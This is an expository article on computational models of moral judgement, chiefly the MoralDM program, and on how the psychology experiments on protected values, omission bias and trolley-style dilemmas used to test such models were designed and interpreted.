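# Computational models of moral judgement tested against human choices in dilemmas

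## What utility theory predicts and how moral choices depart from it

A computational model of moral judgement is a program or set of equations that takes a description of a moral choice and outputs a judgement. Some researchers build these models to explain how people judge, others to guide machines that will have to make their own choices. One way to test a model is to run it on dilemmas that psychologists have already given to human subjects and check whether its output matches what most of them chose. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas*, describe a moral dilemma as a choice in which each option demands a hard moral trade-off and feeling torn is a fitting response. The most revealing tests use dilemmas in which people reject the option with the better total outcome, because a program that only adds up benefits and harms will select that option.

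In a widely used example, Africa is suffering a famine, and a convoy of trucks is taking food to one refugee camp. A second camp holds more people. Sending the convoy there instead will save 1,000 lives, but 100 people in the first camp will die. The dilemma comes from the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, who studied choices of this kind in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999).

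### The sum and the refusal

Utility theory, in the narrow sense used here, predicts that people choose the option with the highest outcome utility, which is the summed value of its consequences. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) calculated outcome utilities for the convoy dilemma in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, which presents MoralDM, a program they built to reproduce human choices in such cases. They counted each life saved as plus one and each life lost as minus one. Diverting the convoy saves 1,000 lives and loses 100, which gives +900, while leaving it on its route gives −900. Utility theory therefore predicts that people will divert the convoy, but participants tended to refuse.

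The calculation counts every life twice, once as a gain under one option and once as a loss under the other, so the two totals differ by 1,800 although the options differ by only 900 deaths. This does not change the ranking of the options, and it matters only in models that use the size of the difference, such as MoralDM.

Economists and decision theorists use "utility theory" more broadly. In expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option and chooses the option with the largest total. The utilities are the person's own, and the theory does not specify what they must be. Baron (2025), in *Are Moral Judgments Rational?*, calls utilitarianism the natural extension of this theory to decisions that affect many people, and in life-and-death problems this extension amounts to counting expected deaths. The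 convoy dilemma states its outcomes as certain, so the expected number of deaths is simply the stated number. To predict that people will divert the trucks, expected utility theory needs the extra assumption that they care only about deaths and weigh every death equally.

### The vocabulary of refusal

Psychologists have several terms for the ways people's moral choices depart from utility theory. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) gave that name to values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. Lim and Baron give the example of a person who, when asked how many animal species may die out each year, answers that none may, under any circumstances. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) instead uses the term sacred values for those that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which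 rules out comparing them with ordinary goods. Baron considers protected and sacred values essentially the same phenomenon.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes protected values in economic terms, as having an infinite rate of substitution with other goods. If a forest is protected in this sense, for example, no sum of money makes up for its loss.

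Infinite value, however, does not by itself explain the convoy refusals. People die whichever way the trucks go, so if each life had infinite worth, both options would be infinitely bad and the sum could not rank them. The refusal makes sense if people are protecting a rule about their own actions, such as a rule against causing deaths. This is close to Baron and Spranca's proposal that protected values arise from rules about actions. Baron and Leshner cite supporting evidence from investors' choices. People with a protected value for forests think it wrong to buy shares in a firm that fells them, even if the purchase would leave the share price and everyone else's behaviour unchanged. An account based only on outcomes cannot explain that judgement, because the purchase has no outcome to object to.

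Such values may not be as absolute as people say. Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 situations, including felling an old-growth forest and removing dying patients' organs without consent, and then asked them to think of benefits great enough to justify each one. The students could think of counterexamples for about half of the values they had called absolute, but changed their answers for only about a tenth of them. Tetlock and colleagues caution that what a community declares about a sacred value is an expressed preference, which its members' actual choices may contradict. This caution applies to every questionnaire in this field.

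Omission bias is a preference for harm that results from inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. Baron's example is the whooping-cough vaccine of the 1980s, which sometimes caused a disease much like the one it prevented, though at a much lower rate. In a laboratory study, many people did not want such a vaccine, even though refusing it raised their own risk. Baron now considers the term misleading because a simple preference for leaving things as they are plays only a minor part. He attributes the bias more to rules that forbid particular acts and to a narrow idea of causation, in which a person causes a death only if a chain of events leads from that person's action to it. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron found that the bias was larger when people held a protected value, which fits the idea that these values concern acts.

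Quantity sensitivity is how much a choice changes when the numbers at stake change. Someone who says that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one shows very little of it. Baron and Leshner report that people make this kind of judgement more often about values they protect than about other values.

In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin contrast deontological judgement, which looks at the means and holds that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, with consequentialist judgement, which looks only at outcomes. In one of their test items, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 other species downstream. Keeping the dam shut to avoid causing any extinction is a deontological judgement, while opening it to lose 2 species rather than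 20 is a consequentialist one.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as consequentialist. The handbook chapter *direct consequentialism unlimited* defends a form of consequentialism in which acts can have value because of the dispositions behind them, such as respect. Psychologists use the labels more crudely. Baron stresses that calling a choice "deontological" means only that it agrees with what a deontological system would recommend, not that the subject had any such system in mind.

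### What it means for utility theory to fail

*MoralDM*, the other paper on the program by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, claims that "traditional utility theories fail to predict the subjects' responses" to the test dilemmas. This is correct if utility is a sum over outcomes, but whether it holds for utility functions in general depends on what the function is allowed to include.

Suppose a person counts deaths but also applies a fixed penalty of c lives to any action that causes deaths. Diverting the convoy then scores −100 − c, and leaving it alone scores −1,000, so the person refuses to divert it whenever c is greater than 900. This refusal is rational by the standards of expected utility theory, because the person is maximising a utility function that gives weight to acts as well as outcomes. A true protected value corresponds to a penalty so large that no number of lives saved can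 offset it.

The weight could instead be a multiplier, so that each death caused by acting counts w times as much as a death the person merely allows. Diverting then scores −100w, and the person refuses whenever w is greater than 10. A single refusal is consistent with either a fixed penalty or a multiplier. So is a single measurement of the person's harm threshold, the largest harm from acting that they would accept to prevent a given larger harm. For example, someone who would accept at most 50 deaths in the first camp to save 1,000 people in the second could have a penalty of 950 or a multiplier of 20. If 2,000 people are at risk in the second camp, however, the fixed penalty predicts a threshold of 1,050 deaths and the multiplier predicts 100.

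Predictions of this sort give an act-sensitive utility function testable content. A modeller who can choose the weights freely can make almost any single choice come out as the best one, so the same weights must also fit choices in other dilemmas. In another of Ritov and Baron's items, a traffic-safety programme saves 50 lives a year in one area, and moving the funds would save 200 lives elsewhere but lose those 50. Most participants left the money where it was. A person with a fixed penalty of 500 lives would do the same, but would send the convoy to the second camp. Anyone who refuses in both cases must have a penalty above 900 or a multiplier above 10, which can be tested with a further dilemma.

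Some findings are hard to explain even with a utility function that includes acts. Baron recounts an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a disease will kill 600 people if nobody intervenes. One group of subjects chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and most preferred the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, and most took the gamble. The two pairs of options have the same acts and outcomes and differ only in wording, so a function defined over acts and outcomes cannot produce both majorities.

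The weight people give to acts can also depend on how the researcher presents the choice. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated a decision to do harm in isolation, their approval varied with the moral rules they endorsed. When they evaluated both choices together, total harm influenced their approval, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. A modeller who estimated c from the isolated judgements would therefore mispredict the side-by-side ones. This is a more serious problem for utility models than the convoy, because adding another term for acts does not solve it.

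### Prediction, process and what a machine should do

A model that sends back the majority's answer to the convoy dilemma may still leave open how people arrive at it. Predicting choices and reproducing the mental process behind them are separate aims, and Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give an unusually clean case of the gap between them. In the experiments they describe, participants chose between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of painful electric shocks, which went either to themselves or to an anonymous other person. The value of the more harmful option is

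V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks and κ measures aversion to harm. With κ at 0.75, a participant needs three units of money to make up for each shock. A further equation turns V into a probability of choosing the harmful option, so the model allows for inconsistent choices.

This model described the choices better than the alternatives the researchers tried. On average, κ was higher for shocks to others than for shocks to oneself, meaning that people gave up more money to spare a stranger than to spare themselves. Because κ is an exchange rate between money and pain, it could be higher for others either because a stranger's pain feels worse or because money earned by hurting a stranger feels less valuable. The choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, since both give the same κ. Brain scans favoured the second. The more a participant's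 κ for others exceeded their κ for themselves, the more weakly the brain's valuation network responded to money earned by hurting someone else.

Deciding what a machine should do is a separate aim from predicting people's choices or reproducing the process behind them, which are both descriptive aims in Baron's terms. He distinguishes descriptive models, which explain people's choices psychologically, from normative models, which set the standard for a good choice, and prescriptive models, which are procedures for coming closer to that standard. His example of a prescriptive procedure is long division. The definition of division determines the correct quotient, but a pupil still needs a method for finding it. A designer who shares Baron's utilitarian standard would want a descriptive model of the convoy dilemma to reproduce people's refusal to send the trucks to the second camp, but would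 want a machine in charge of real food aid to send them there.

Utilitarians do not always recommend calculating the consequences of each choice directly. Baron discusses John Stuart Mill's argument that people should sometimes follow a rule even when breaking it seems likely to do more good, because their estimates of the consequences are unreliable. Baron observes that almost all terrorists have judged that their cause justified the deaths, and the vast majority were wrong. A machine with poor estimates might do better to follow a rule for the same reason. This argument depends on how often such estimates are wrong, and counting how many subjects refused to divert a convoy does not measure that.

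### Why the builders went to psychology for their tests

Early work on machine ethics often pursued these aims together. The full title of *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* describes a model for "human and artificial agents", and the paper concedes that no computer system of its day could make sophisticated moral decisions. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, a later paper from the group behind MoralDM, Blass and Forbus argue that moral reasoning should be modelled accurately because AI systems have a growing place in people's lives. They move from what machines will need to how people think, a step that is easy to miss.

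Moral philosophy has no agreed set of correct answers for testing a program. Published psychology experiments can serve instead, because each provides a short written dilemma, a fixed pair of options and a record of what people chose. Dehghani and colleagues counted a decision by MoralDM as correct when it matched the majority's choice. They said that evaluation against psychological studies distinguished their work from CARA, another project that modelled how cultural groups make decisions. The dilemmas also suited the test because Ritov and Baron had written theirs to bring out omission bias. A program that only summed outcomes would do badly on them, so a good score would at least show that a program did more than that.

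Dehghani and colleagues took their dilemmas from other people's experiments, which also gave some protection against tailorability, the risk that modellers encode a dilemma in whatever way makes their program give the wanted answer. A team that invents its own test cases can favour its program without meaning to. The researchers also used a language system shared by several projects to help turn simplified English into logical statements. People still rewrote the stories and guided the translation, so the protection was partial.

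*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes two main approaches to building moral decision-making into AI. One extends game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to include moral reasoning. The other applies machine learning to data sets of human judgements. In the second approach, researchers use people's answers to train the program as well as to test it.

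In either use, the program depends on which question the subjects answered. Baron points out that many experiments ask whether an act is "acceptable", which can be true of both options in a dilemma or of neither, while others ask which option the person should choose, or would choose. Some subjects say they know they should act but could not bring themselves to do it. Their answers to "should" and "would" differ, so a program that predicts one correctly will get the other wrong.

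## The experiments that supplied the test dilemmas

Dehghani and colleagues took their test cases from two sets of experiments, one by Ritov and Baron and the other by Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich, psychologists at the University of Göttingen. Waldmann and Dieterich studied variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The two teams asked for different kinds of answer, and researchers who later changed the questions sometimes got the opposite result.

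### A yes or no, then a number

In the dam dilemma, which Bartels and Medin reprint, Ritov and Baron first asked subjects whether they would open a dam, losing 2 species of fish to save 20. They then asked for each subject's harm threshold, here the largest number of extinctions at which the subject would still open the dam.

Dividing the threshold by the harm that follows from doing nothing gives an index from 0 to 1. In the dam story, doing nothing leads to 20 extinctions, so a subject who would open the dam if it caused up to 5 extinctions scores 5/20, or 0.25. A subject who would not cause any extinctions scores 0, and one who cared only about the total would accept up to 19 and score 0.95. Psychologists interpret a low score as low quantity sensitivity. In the dam and convoy stories, acting causes a tenth of the harm that doing nothing would, so anyone who agrees to act in the story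 as written should score at least 0.1.

A separate question identified protected values. Subjects read a phrase such as "causing the extinction of fish species" and said whether they did not object to it, would accept it for a great enough benefit, or would not accept it however great the benefit. Those who chose the last response counted as having a protected value, and they also gave lower thresholds. In his doctoral thesis, *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2007) calls this result "intuitive if not circular", because people are stating the same unwillingness twice, once in the abstract and once about a story.

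Ritov and Baron found a correlation between protected values and omission bias. It shows who is more likely to refuse, and it would hold whether most subjects refused or only a few did. The claim that most refused comes from Dehghani and colleagues. Bartels and Medin say only that "some participants" would not open the dam.

### The same dilemmas with five questions

Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates the convoy and dam dilemmas and a third about logging, in which the subject can give a company 100 square miles of national park in exchange for 1,000 square miles of similar old-growth forest. Half the students answered Ritov and Baron's two questions, and the other half answered five yes-or-no questions about each dilemma, in a format adapted from Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb. In the dam dilemma, for example, the second group said whether they would open the dam if doing so killed 2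 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18. Their score was the highest proportion of harm they accepted, from 0 for five refusals to 0.9 for accepting the loss of 18 species out of 20.

Students who held more protected values on the three topics tended to have lower average scores on Ritov and Baron's questions (r = −.57) but to score higher on the five questions (r = .38). The thesis gives the average scores for each dilemma.

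| Dilemma | Question format | Students with a protected value | Mean score without one | Mean score with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy | Yes/no and threshold | 78% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Convoy | Five questions | 78% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Forest | Yes/no and threshold | 41% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Forest | Five questions | 46% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Dam | Yes/no and threshold | 35% | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Dam | Five questions | 41% | 0.47 | 0.66 |

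The reversal is statistically reliable for the forest and the dam. For the convoy, the differences are in the same direction, but neither is reliable. Nearly everyone had a protected value for human life, which left only about eight students without one in each format to compare with the rest.

Bartels and Medin attribute the reversal to attention. Asking "would you open the dam?" makes people think about whether to do any harm at all, while people who see a series of rising numbers infer that some trade is expected and that their task is to find a good one. Bartels and Medin borrow an analogy from Daniel Kahneman, in which someone may refuse to sell an heirloom at any price but, having decided to sell, may insist on the best price out of the same respect for it. On this view, people with protected values care more about both the rule and the outcome, and the question determines which concern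 dominates.

Baron raised a different possibility, which Bartels and Medin report in a footnote. A student who says yes to all five questions gets the top score, 0.9, despite giving the same answer whatever the number. Such a student may simply prefer to act. If many high scorers were like this, the five-question result would show that people with protected values are more inclined to intervene, not that they pay closer attention to quantities.

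The averages also limit how many students can have refused the original trade. In the threshold format, the mean for the whole convoy group was about 0.61, so no more than about 43% could have refused, even if all of them gave a threshold just under 0.1 and everyone else gave the maximum of 1. In the five-question format the limits are lower, at about 30% for the convoy, 29% for the forest and 39% for the dam. Each format had only 37 students, and the 43% figure assumes that nobody named a threshold above the harm prevented, which the wording allows but does not encourage. Still, a program that only counted lives would have agreed with most of these students about the convoy. The majority refusal that Dehghani and colleagues used as their standard therefore depends on the subjects and on the question.

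Protected values are not very stable either. In another study, Bartels asked people the same 23 protected-value questions twice in one academic quarter. The average correlation between the two answers to a question was only .35, and he concludes that a single question is a poor way to establish whether someone has a moral commitment on an issue. The students' commitments on unrelated topics, such as the jailing of political dissenters, had only a weak and statistically unreliable link with their scores in either format. This suggests that the effects come more from values about the resource at stake than from a general habit of following rules, although Bartels and Medin do not rule out such a habit.

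### Moving the bomb or moving the person

Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, asked whether people judge a sacrifice differently depending on what the rescuer acts on. In an agent intervention, the rescuer acts on the thing that causes the harm, such as a trolley, and in a patient intervention, on the person who will be harmed. Waldmann and Dieterich wrote both versions of four dilemmas, keeping the number of people at stake the same.

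| Dilemma | At risk if nobody acts | Agent intervention | Patient intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 bus passengers | Redirect the train to a side track, where it hits a bus with 2 passengers | Push cars that shove a bus with 2 passengers onto the track in place of the first bus |
| Bomb | 9 restaurant guests | Throw the bomb onto the patio, where it kills 1 guest | Throw 1 guest onto the bomb |
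| Virus | 4 patients facing paraplegia | Redirect the virus through the ventilation into a room with 1 patient | Take bone marrow from 1 patient, who becomes paraplegic |
| Torpedo | 6 soldiers on a boat | Destroy the torpedo by remote control, sinking a submarine with 3 soldiers | Order 3 soldiers to steer their boat so that it draws the torpedo |

Utility theory recommends acting in all eight stories. In the first experiment, 56 students rated whether a person in the story should take the action, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). Each student read all four dilemmas in either the agent or the patient variant. Those who read the agent variants tended to recommend action, and those who read the patient variants tended to advise against it. This happened in every dilemma, and the overall difference was very large, with the two groups' averages 1.71 standard deviations apart (F(1,54)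 = 39.9, d = 1.71).

The effect depends on people not seeing both variants. In pilot research, subjects who saw both noticed the similarity and carried their judgement from one to the other, which removed the difference. Bartels later found something similar for decisions judged side by side. A student who advises against throwing the guest onto the bomb might therefore answer differently after considering the patio variant.

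Waldmann and Dieterich's explanation is "intervention myopia", in which people judge an action by following whatever it moves and comparing where that thing ends up with and without the action. If the action moves the train, people compare hitting ten people with hitting two, which favours acting. If it moves the bus with two passengers, they compare those two passengers being safe with the same two being harmed. They still consider the ten passengers on the other bus, but give them less weight.

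The doctrine of double effect, an older principle, could explain the same answers. On one common reading, it permits harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. In every patient variant, the victims serve as a means, as when the guest's body shields the others from the bomb. In the agent variants, the deaths are side effects.

The second experiment separated the two explanations with a new version of the train story, in which the side track loops back to the main line. The redirected train would go round the loop and hit the ten passengers if the bus with two passengers did not stop it. The rescuer still acts on the train, but now needs it to hit the bus with two passengers. Each of 123 students read one of three versions, with a diagram.

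| Version of the train story | What the harm to the two passengers is | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the train to an ordinary side track | Side effect | 4.85 |
| Redirect the train to a looping side track | Means | 4.74 |
| Push the smaller bus onto the track | Means | 3.73 |

Using the two passengers as a means made no reliable difference as long as the rescuer acted on the train. Moving the passengers, however, lowered the rating by about 0.8 of a standard deviation compared with the loop. Marc Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman had obtained a different result with a looping track, where approval fell between the levels for their other two versions. Waldmann and Dieterich suggest that the wording caused this, because the earlier story introduced the victim as a "heavy object" that would slow the trolley before revealing that the object was a man. This is plausible, but they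 did not test it.

The average of 3.73 makes the train story hard to use as a test. It is above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, on the side of acting, whereas participants in the first experiment recommended not acting for the same patient intervention. It is also too close to the midpoint to show clearly which side people favoured. With 40 students and a standard deviation of 1.62, the standard error is about 0.26, larger than the distance from 3.5. The experiment replicates the difference between agent and patient interventions but gives no clear "do not act" answer for a program to match.

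Waldmann and Dieterich note the general shift towards action but do not explain it. One change between the experiments was the diagram, which showed the scene and both options. If people neglect the ten passengers because their attention is elsewhere, a picture showing the passengers might well reduce that neglect. Each student also read one story instead of four. Either change could have moved the ratings, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

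### Whether people prefer harm by omission

Connolly and Reb devised the five-question format to challenge claims of omission bias. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003), they varied the risks of vaccinating and of not vaccinating, and found no evidence that people preferred harm from not vaccinating to harm from vaccinating.

Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, objected that the threshold question leaves much more room for omission bias than for the opposite bias. Anyone who stops short of an almost even trade counts as showing omission bias, including someone who would give up 900 square miles of forest to save 1,000. To show the opposite bias, a subject would have to offer more than 1,000 square miles to save 1,000, which would seem absurd.

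Their own experiment made the options more symmetrical. Seventy-eight students considered four environmental problems, including contaminated drinking water and carbon dioxide emissions. For each problem, they chose between acting and doing nothing, and both options had the same expected outcome. One option was certain and the other was a gamble, and the wording described either gains or losses. Students with three or four protected values chose to act 66% of the time, compared with 45% for students with one or none.

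Tanner and Medin measured protected values differently from Ritov and Baron, however. They counted a student as having one if the student agreed that "people should do this no matter how small the benefits". That is a commitment to act, so people who hold it would be expected to choose action. Ritov and Baron had asked about things that people must never do. The two findings are compatible if some absolute values forbid actions and others require them, and the reasons Tanner and Medin's students gave fit this reading. The students cited a moral obligation to act in 37% of their choices to act, but cited a prohibition on harmful acts in only 13% of their choices to do nothing.

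The experiment also qualifies the framing effect that Kahneman and Tversky found with their disease problem. Changing the wording from gains to losses sharply altered the choices of students with few protected values. When the wording described gains, 69% of them chose to act if acting was the certain option and 13% if it was the gamble. When the wording described losses, the figures were 31% and 69%. Students with many protected values preferred to act under both wordings. A single set of act weights might therefore describe their choices in these problems better than those of people with few protected values.

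In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) replied to these critics with a literature review and new data. They also considered Prentice and Koehler's proposal that some apparent omission bias is a preference for what is normal. The two are hard to tell apart in the convoy case because the trucks are already on their way to the first camp, so refusing to divert them means both doing nothing and keeping to the plan. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, Baron and Ritov (2009) replicated the correlation between protected values and omission bias. They argued that absolute values against omissions are relatively rare because a ban on failing to help, unlike a ban on killing, could create endless obligations that nobody can fully meet.

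The dispute is partly about what omission bias is. If it were only a preference for inaction, it should appear whenever acting and not acting lead to the same number of deaths. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) reviews several experiments in which it did not. In one, a vaccine kills some children while protecting others from a disease. People were much less reluctant to vaccinate if the children it killed were ones the disease could have killed anyway. In another, from *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), people minded deaths after vaccination much less if the vaccine had sometimes failed to work than if it had caused the deaths itself, even though vaccinating led to the same number of deaths in both cases.

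Edward Royzman and Baron found a related result using a story about a missile heading for an airliner. Subjects preferred turning the airliner, so that the missile hit a small plane behind it, to steering the small plane into the missile's path. Royzman and Baron took this as a preference for indirect over direct harm. Waldmann and Dieterich think attention explains it better, since turning the airliner makes people think about the passengers they are saving, while moving the small plane makes them think about the people they are sacrificing. Both explanations fit the missile case, but they can imply different predictions in other cases. For example, subjects approved of diverting a train onto two people, even though this harms them directly.

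The evidence supports a reluctance to cause harm in dilemmas like those Ritov and Baron wrote, but not a general preference for doing nothing. In other choices, people with strong commitments lean towards action. Baron and Goodwin add that people weigh the consequences of acting more heavily than those of not acting, which can produce a slight preference for action when acting brings a gain.

### Subjects who reject the story's terms

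All these results depend on subjects accepting what the story says will happen. Baron and Goodwin tested whether they do, using dilemmas by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017). Gawronski's team had written four versions of each story to separate the effects of consequences, moral rules and a general preference for inaction. In some versions the rule and the consequences favoured the same option. A choice against both looks perverse, and Gawronski's team attributed such choices to a general bias towards acting or not acting. Baron and Goodwin suspected that many subjects had disagreed with the experimenters about which option was better.

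They gave 100 members of an internet panel five stories, two of them taken from Gawronski's team, and asked which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either. On the two borrowed stories, 26% to 40% of choices were perverse by the experimenters' classification, but only 4% to 9% were perverse by the subjects' own judgements of rules and outcomes. One of these stories concerned a ransom that would save a journalist from beheading but pay for weapons that would kill more people. A subject who favoured paying thought those deaths would probably happen anyway. In the other, about a virus, subjects proposed flying in specialists or quarantining the patient, which were not among the options.

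Some of this disagreement may result from the choice instead of causing it. When a story set a rule against the better outcome, subjects often judged that the rule and the outcome favoured the same option, and in 94% of those cases it was the option they had chosen. Baron and Goodwin call this "belief overkill", in which people persuade themselves that there was no conflict. They also point out that the judgement could have come first and led to the choice. Carelessness contributed too, since people who answered faster gave more perverse responses.

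Baron and Goodwin did not test the convoy, and they expect the problem to be worse in far-fetched stories than in realistic ones about topics such as vaccination. Ritov and Baron had tried to rule out one alternative by stating that "airplanes cannot be used". But people do reject the terms of their dilemmas. In an unpublished study that Tanner and Medin describe, subjects often declined the forest trade because the national park might have historical or sentimental value, although they were told that the trees and scenery in the two areas were much the same. Bartels mentions colleagues who were investigating whether people doubt that the fish will die if the dam stays shut.

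The amount of doubt needed to make a refusal consistent with utility theory depends on how many lives are at stake. Suppose a subject is sure that diverting the convoy will kill 100 people but puts the chance that it will save the other 1,000 at p. Diverting it then saves 1,000p lives on average, so refusing is better only if p is below one in ten, which is a very low estimate for a food delivery. In the torpedo dilemma, where three soldiers would be sacrificed to save six, refusing is better if the chance of success is below one in two.

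Doubt about whether the rescue would work could also explain part of the difference between agent and patient interventions. Waldmann and Dieterich matched the numbers of victims, but a reader may find it easier to believe that a bomb thrown onto a patio will spare the restaurant than that one guest's body will shield nine others. Their subjects rated only what the person in the story should do. Asking them how likely the rescue was to work, much as Baron and Goodwin asked about outcomes, would help to separate moral objections from practical ones.

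## How MoralDM reaches a decision

MoralDM takes a dilemma written in simplified English and returns one of its options. It translates the story into logical statements, looks for sacred values, adds up the lives saved and lost under each option, and checks whether the two totals are close or far apart. One module then applies moral rules to the result, while another looks for similar dilemmas that the program has already solved. Dehghani and colleagues follow the convoy dilemma through these steps and conclude that the trucks stay on their route, as most subjects reportedly wanted, but the arithmetic they print does not lead to that answer.

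### From a story to logical statements

The program cannot read the dilemma as Ritov and Baron wrote it, so the researchers rewrite it in four short sentences. In their version, a convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp in Africa, and 1,000 people in a second camp will die. The reader, addressed as "you", can save them by ordering the convoy to go there. The last sentence is "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp."

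This simplified version leaves out the remark that airplanes are unavailable, which the program does not need. It also makes the order the cause of the deaths. Ritov and Baron wrote that 100 people would die "as a result" of diverting the trucks, so a subject could still think that the famine kills them.

A language system called Explanation Agent NLU then translates the sentences one at a time into logical statements. When a sentence has several possible meanings, the user chooses on a screen what the words mean and which phrases belong together, and the system builds the full statements from those choices. Dehghani (2009) gives the example of the word "in", which can play several roles, in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, the doctoral thesis that describes the program most fully.

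For the convoy, the statements record that "you" give an order, that the convoy receives it and that it causes the deaths of a set of 100 people. The definitions of terms such as "ordering" and "dying" come from ResearchCyc, a database of everyday knowledge from the company Cycorp. None of the four sentences mentions a choice, but the system infers one because "you" can save people by giving an order. It then adds inaction as the alternative, and links the order to the rescue and inaction to the 1,000 deaths.

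Dehghani and colleagues present this procedure as a safeguard against tailoring the model's inputs to produce the desired result. Other projects also use Explanation Agent NLU, including a model of how people assign blame, so nobody designed its conventions specifically for the convoy scenario.

That argument about the translation is reasonable, but people still write the input. In another of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, an office can withdraw its support from a plant with 50 workers and use the money to keep open a plant with 500. The simplified version includes the sentence "You can save them by transferring the financial support", which has the same pattern as the convoy sentence about saving people by giving an order. The original does not mention saving anyone. The researchers may have chosen the pattern because the language system handles it well, but it also makes the two stories more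 alike for a program that searches for analogies. In one test, the system could not translate eight of the twelve dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those by hand.

### Sacred values and sums of lives

MoralDM detects sacred values using a list. The version in Dehghani's thesis has ten entries, each pairing a kind of thing with something that can happen to it, such as a person with dying, a forest with deforestation or a factory worker with being laid off. For each option, the program works out what kind of event follows and whom or what it affects, then checks whether that pair is on the list. Sending the convoy to the second camp leads to people dying, so the dilemma involves a sacred value.

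The researchers wrote this list themselves, so they could also have tailored it to the test dilemmas. One entry pairs an army with operating in a nature reserve, which is so specific that it was presumably meant for a particular dilemma. The list also assigns the same sacred values to a whole culture, so MoralDM would give the same answer for all of Bartels and Medin's students, although fewer than half of them had a protected value for forests or fish.

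To calculate utilities, the program uses a second list, which contains events that count as bad. Dying is on this list, and adding up the lives gives totals of +900 for diverting the convoy and −900 for inaction.

### Judging whether two totals are close

A program that only compared +900 with −900 would divert the trucks. MoralDM therefore needs to represent people's lower sensitivity to quantity when a sacred value is at stake. It does this with order-of-magnitude reasoning, which engineers developed to compare quantities roughly. In *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues explain the technique with an image from Olivier Raiman, who worked on such methods. The image is of a coarse balance that can weigh things with more or less precision, so that 90 and 100 weigh the same if the balance is coarse enough.

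MoralDM uses a simplified version of a system by Philippe Dague. It has three relations between two numbers, A and B, and a parameter k, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

- A is "close to" B if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|).
- B is "greater than" A if |A| ≤ k × |B|.
- A is "distant from" B if |A − B| > k × max(|A|, |B|).

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, and "max" means the larger of two numbers. With k at 0.2, 90 and 100 are close, because their difference of 10 is less than 0.2 × 100, but 50 and 100 are distant. A higher k allows larger differences to count as close, which makes the program less sensitive to quantity. As printed, the definitions make any two numbers either close or distant, never both. One number can be "greater than" another in either case, but the rules that choose between options do not use this relation.

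The program sets k afresh for each dilemma. It starts with

k = 1 − |a/b|,

where a and b are the two utilities. If these are 80 and 100, k starts at 0.2, and the difference of 20 is exactly 0.2 × 100. The pair is then on the border of counting as close, and the slightest reduction in k would make it distant.

A second quantity, ε, determines how far k moves from this starting point. It equals k/(1 − k) when k is below one half, and (1 − k)/k otherwise. The program adds ε to k if the dilemma involves a sacred value and subtracts ε otherwise. The causal structure of the story can also move k.

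For the convoy, Dehghani and colleagues report that k starts at 0 and ε is 1, so the sacred value raises k to 1. They say this makes the two utilities close, whereas without a sacred value k would have stayed at 0 and the utilities would have been distant.

### Choosing by rule

The first-principles module, which applies moral rules, has three methods. At most one of them produces an answer for any given dilemma.

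| Method | When it applies | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No sacred value | The option with the highest utility |
| Pure-deontological | A sacred value, and no order-of-magnitude difference between the utilities | The option that does not violate the sacred value |
| Utilitarian-deontological | A sacred value, and an order-of-magnitude difference between the utilities | The option with the highest utility |

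Only the pure-deontological method can go against utility theory. The utilitarian-deontological method is meant to let utility override a sacred value when the utilities of the two choices are far enough apart. The convoy dilemma involves a sacred value, and Dehghani and colleagues treat its utilities as close, so the pure-deontological method applies and selects inaction.

People die under both options, so neither leaves the sacred value intact, and it is not obvious why MoralDM should choose inaction. The code in Dehghani's appendix handles this by making inaction a condition of the pure-deontological rule. In the stored solution to the plant dilemma, for example, the program records a sacred value under both options and then selects inaction.

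People with a sacred value would rather not act. MoralDM's programmers supply this preference, and the rest of the system determines when it applies, so the model does not explain why people have it.

### Choosing by analogy

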